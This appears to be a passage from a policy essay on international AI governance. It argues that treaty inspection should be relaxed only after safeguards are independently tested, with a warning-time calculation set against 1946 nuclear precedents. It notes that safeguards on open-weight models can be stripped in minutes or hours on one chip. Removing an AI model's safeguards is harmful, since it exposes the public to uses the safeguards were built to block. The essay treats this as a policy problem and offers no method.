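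MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, mainly to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. A common argument against including open models is that reviewing them would be pointless because users can remove their safeguards, sometimes in minutes. This argument for lighter control relies on the weakness of a technical fix, whereas the excuse argument predicts that people will skip an institution because a fix seems strong.

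MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that users can remove the safeguards from closed models too. He proposes banning models that fail the review, and says the government could enforce the ban through the websites that host models and the cloud companies that run them. This would probably keep most businesses from using a banned model, but it would do much less to stop someone who already has a copy, since retraining a model takes only a few chips. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and computers abroad, and he wants cooperation with China to deal with them.

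A review would be useful however weak a model's safeguards were, because a government could test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI because he thinks it would destroy the technology's potential. He also said that "we have to watch it", and he did not claim that safeguards had made AI safe. Some company leaders are saying nearly the opposite of such a claim. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

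No clear case has emerged from international talks of a government using technical safeguards as an excuse to avoid inspection. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) treats the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither that article nor VOA's reports either government citing a model or chip safeguard as a reason to do without inspection. Two articles are thin evidence, and diplomats may say things in private that they don't make public.

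Governments also have little reason yet to claim that technical safeguards make inspection unnecessary, because neither Washington nor Beijing is under pressure to accept inspectors. Chip location checks, which American legislators have promoted, would help enforce export controls rather than relax them. The temptation to make this claim will be greater if negotiators ever consider a text like the MIRI draft, because one side could then offer filtered models or special chips in place of the inspection clauses.

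### Clauses that tie relief to proof

A treaty could bar any reduction in inspection until independent testers had shown that the safeguard worked. The parties would set the pass mark beforehand, and the supplier would not choose the testers. The UN commission's conditional acceptance of denaturing and the IAEA's rules for ending inspection are precedents. Özcan and colleagues propose a comparable rule for open-weight models, under which developers would release a model only if they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks.

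Testers should credit a safeguard only with the resistance they have measured. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* may withstand more tampering than the researchers tried, but a treaty based on that assumption would again depend on a speculative fix.

The order of events could cause resentment. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources and scientific progress first, while the United States kept its bombs. He said these were the only two cards the Soviet Union held, and that the Americans would decide whether to keep playing after seeing them. Countries that receive a shared model might object similarly to accepting full inspection while a rival's engineers were slow to finish the tests. A deadline for the tests, with automatic relief from inspection after a pass, would partly address this complaint.

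Relief should also have a review date. The consultants of 1946 wanted to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous activities, but they set no timetable. If relief continues when the parties fail to agree at the review, a government that benefits from it has a reason to delay. If relief lapses instead, that government has a reason to supply evidence promptly, because delay would mean losing its lighter inspection.

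A review cannot take account of evidence that a government keeps secret, as the United States did with its 1962 plutonium test until 1977. The parties could promise to report any finding that a safeguard does not work, without having to explain how they defeated it. The United States did roughly this when it announced the test. Nobody could enforce such a promise against a government determined to keep a secret, but breaking it would at least violate the agreement.

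Finally, inspection rights should revive when a safeguard fails, much as the IAEA can resume inspecting exempt plutonium. The affected state should not be able to block this in a vote, as it could in the consensus council of the MIRI draft. Wallace thought the long argument over the Baruch Plan's veto was meaningless, because if one country broke the treaty the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. His reasoning works for punishment but not for inspection, because other countries cannot inspect a site unless its government lets them in.

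A right to return is of little use without inspectors to exercise it. The parties would have to keep paying trained staff, maintain the register of sites, and make operators preserve records from the period of lighter inspection. Inspectors would visit less often, but the inspectorate would still exist if the technical fix failed, which would directly address the fear of having no backup. This arrangement would cost money every year to prepare for a failure that might never come, and such budgets are easy to cut. Even a well-funded inspectorate can lose its access, as the IAEA did in Iran.

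These clauses do to some extent bring back the inspection that states had refused, as defenders of partial fixes may object. But a government that trusts its safeguard should expect the extra visits never to happen, so it ought to find them easier to agree to in advance than permanent ones. If it refuses, other states may reasonably suspect that it doubts the safeguard, though it might also be afraid of spies.

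### Yearly visits and a fifteen-month safeguard

The parties also need to know how long a safeguard must last. Suppose inspectors visit once a year and governments need three months to respond to a violation. A party planning to cheat would start just after a visit, which would give it twelve months before the next visit and three more before governments acted. The safeguard must therefore take more than 15 months to undo. This is the warning-time rule, with the gap between visits as the longest detection time. The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice a violation. If each visit had only an even chance of revealing it, inspectors would need two visits for a three-in-four chance, and the safeguard would have to last more than 27 months.

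By the same rule, the gap between visits must be shorter than the time needed to undo the safeguard minus the response time. The table applies this limit to the 1946 estimates and to the filtered open-weight model, assuming a three-month response time.

| Safeguard | Estimated time to undo it | Gap between visits must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| Denatured reactor fuel, consultants' estimate, March 1946 | 24–36 months | 21–33 months |
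| Denatured material, April 1946, separation plants not yet built | 12–36 months | 9–33 months |
| Denatured material, April 1946, separation plants ready | "Some months" | 3 months if "some" means six; no gap is short enough if it means three |
| Filtered open-weight model, effort tested | About 9 hours on one chip | No gap is short enough |

The consultants' estimate easily passes the 15-month test, and by their figures a visit every 18 months would have been enough. The scientists' estimate, made two weeks later, passes only if a country has no separation plant and the work takes longer than the shortest time they gave, so relief would have had to depend on a search for such plants. If the American claim about reactor-grade plutonium is right, relief for that material would have been a mistake from the start.

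Three months is also an optimistic response time, since more than 18 months were not enough to stop Iran's breaches of its enrichment cap. With yearly visits and an 18-month response, a safeguard would have to last more than 30 months, and only the upper end of the 1946 estimates is that long.

The filtered model fails because an attack would have to take about 1,200 times as long as the one the researchers tried for the model to pass. Better filtering would not let a model of that size pass either, because an attacker with the dangerous texts could train an equivalent model from scratch on unregistered chips within weeks.

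A safeguard has a better chance of passing the test on a larger model. Sixteen H100s running for 15 months would perform about 6.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-eighth of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120B. A safeguard on that model would pass against this attacker if removing it took more than an eighth of the original computing, whereas the attack on the small filtered models used one two-thousandth of theirs. But a government with 1,000 H100s could retrain gpt-oss-120B from scratch in about eight weeks, so no safeguard in the model could hold it off for 15 months unless a lack of data or expertise slowed it down.

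The rule also assumes that inspectors visit the place where the violation happens, but nobody visits every office that has downloaded a model. Under these clauses, a filtered open-weight model would not qualify for reduced inspection at present. Its developer could still filter the data, which costs little and hinders amateurs, but negotiators would schedule inspections as if the filter were not there.
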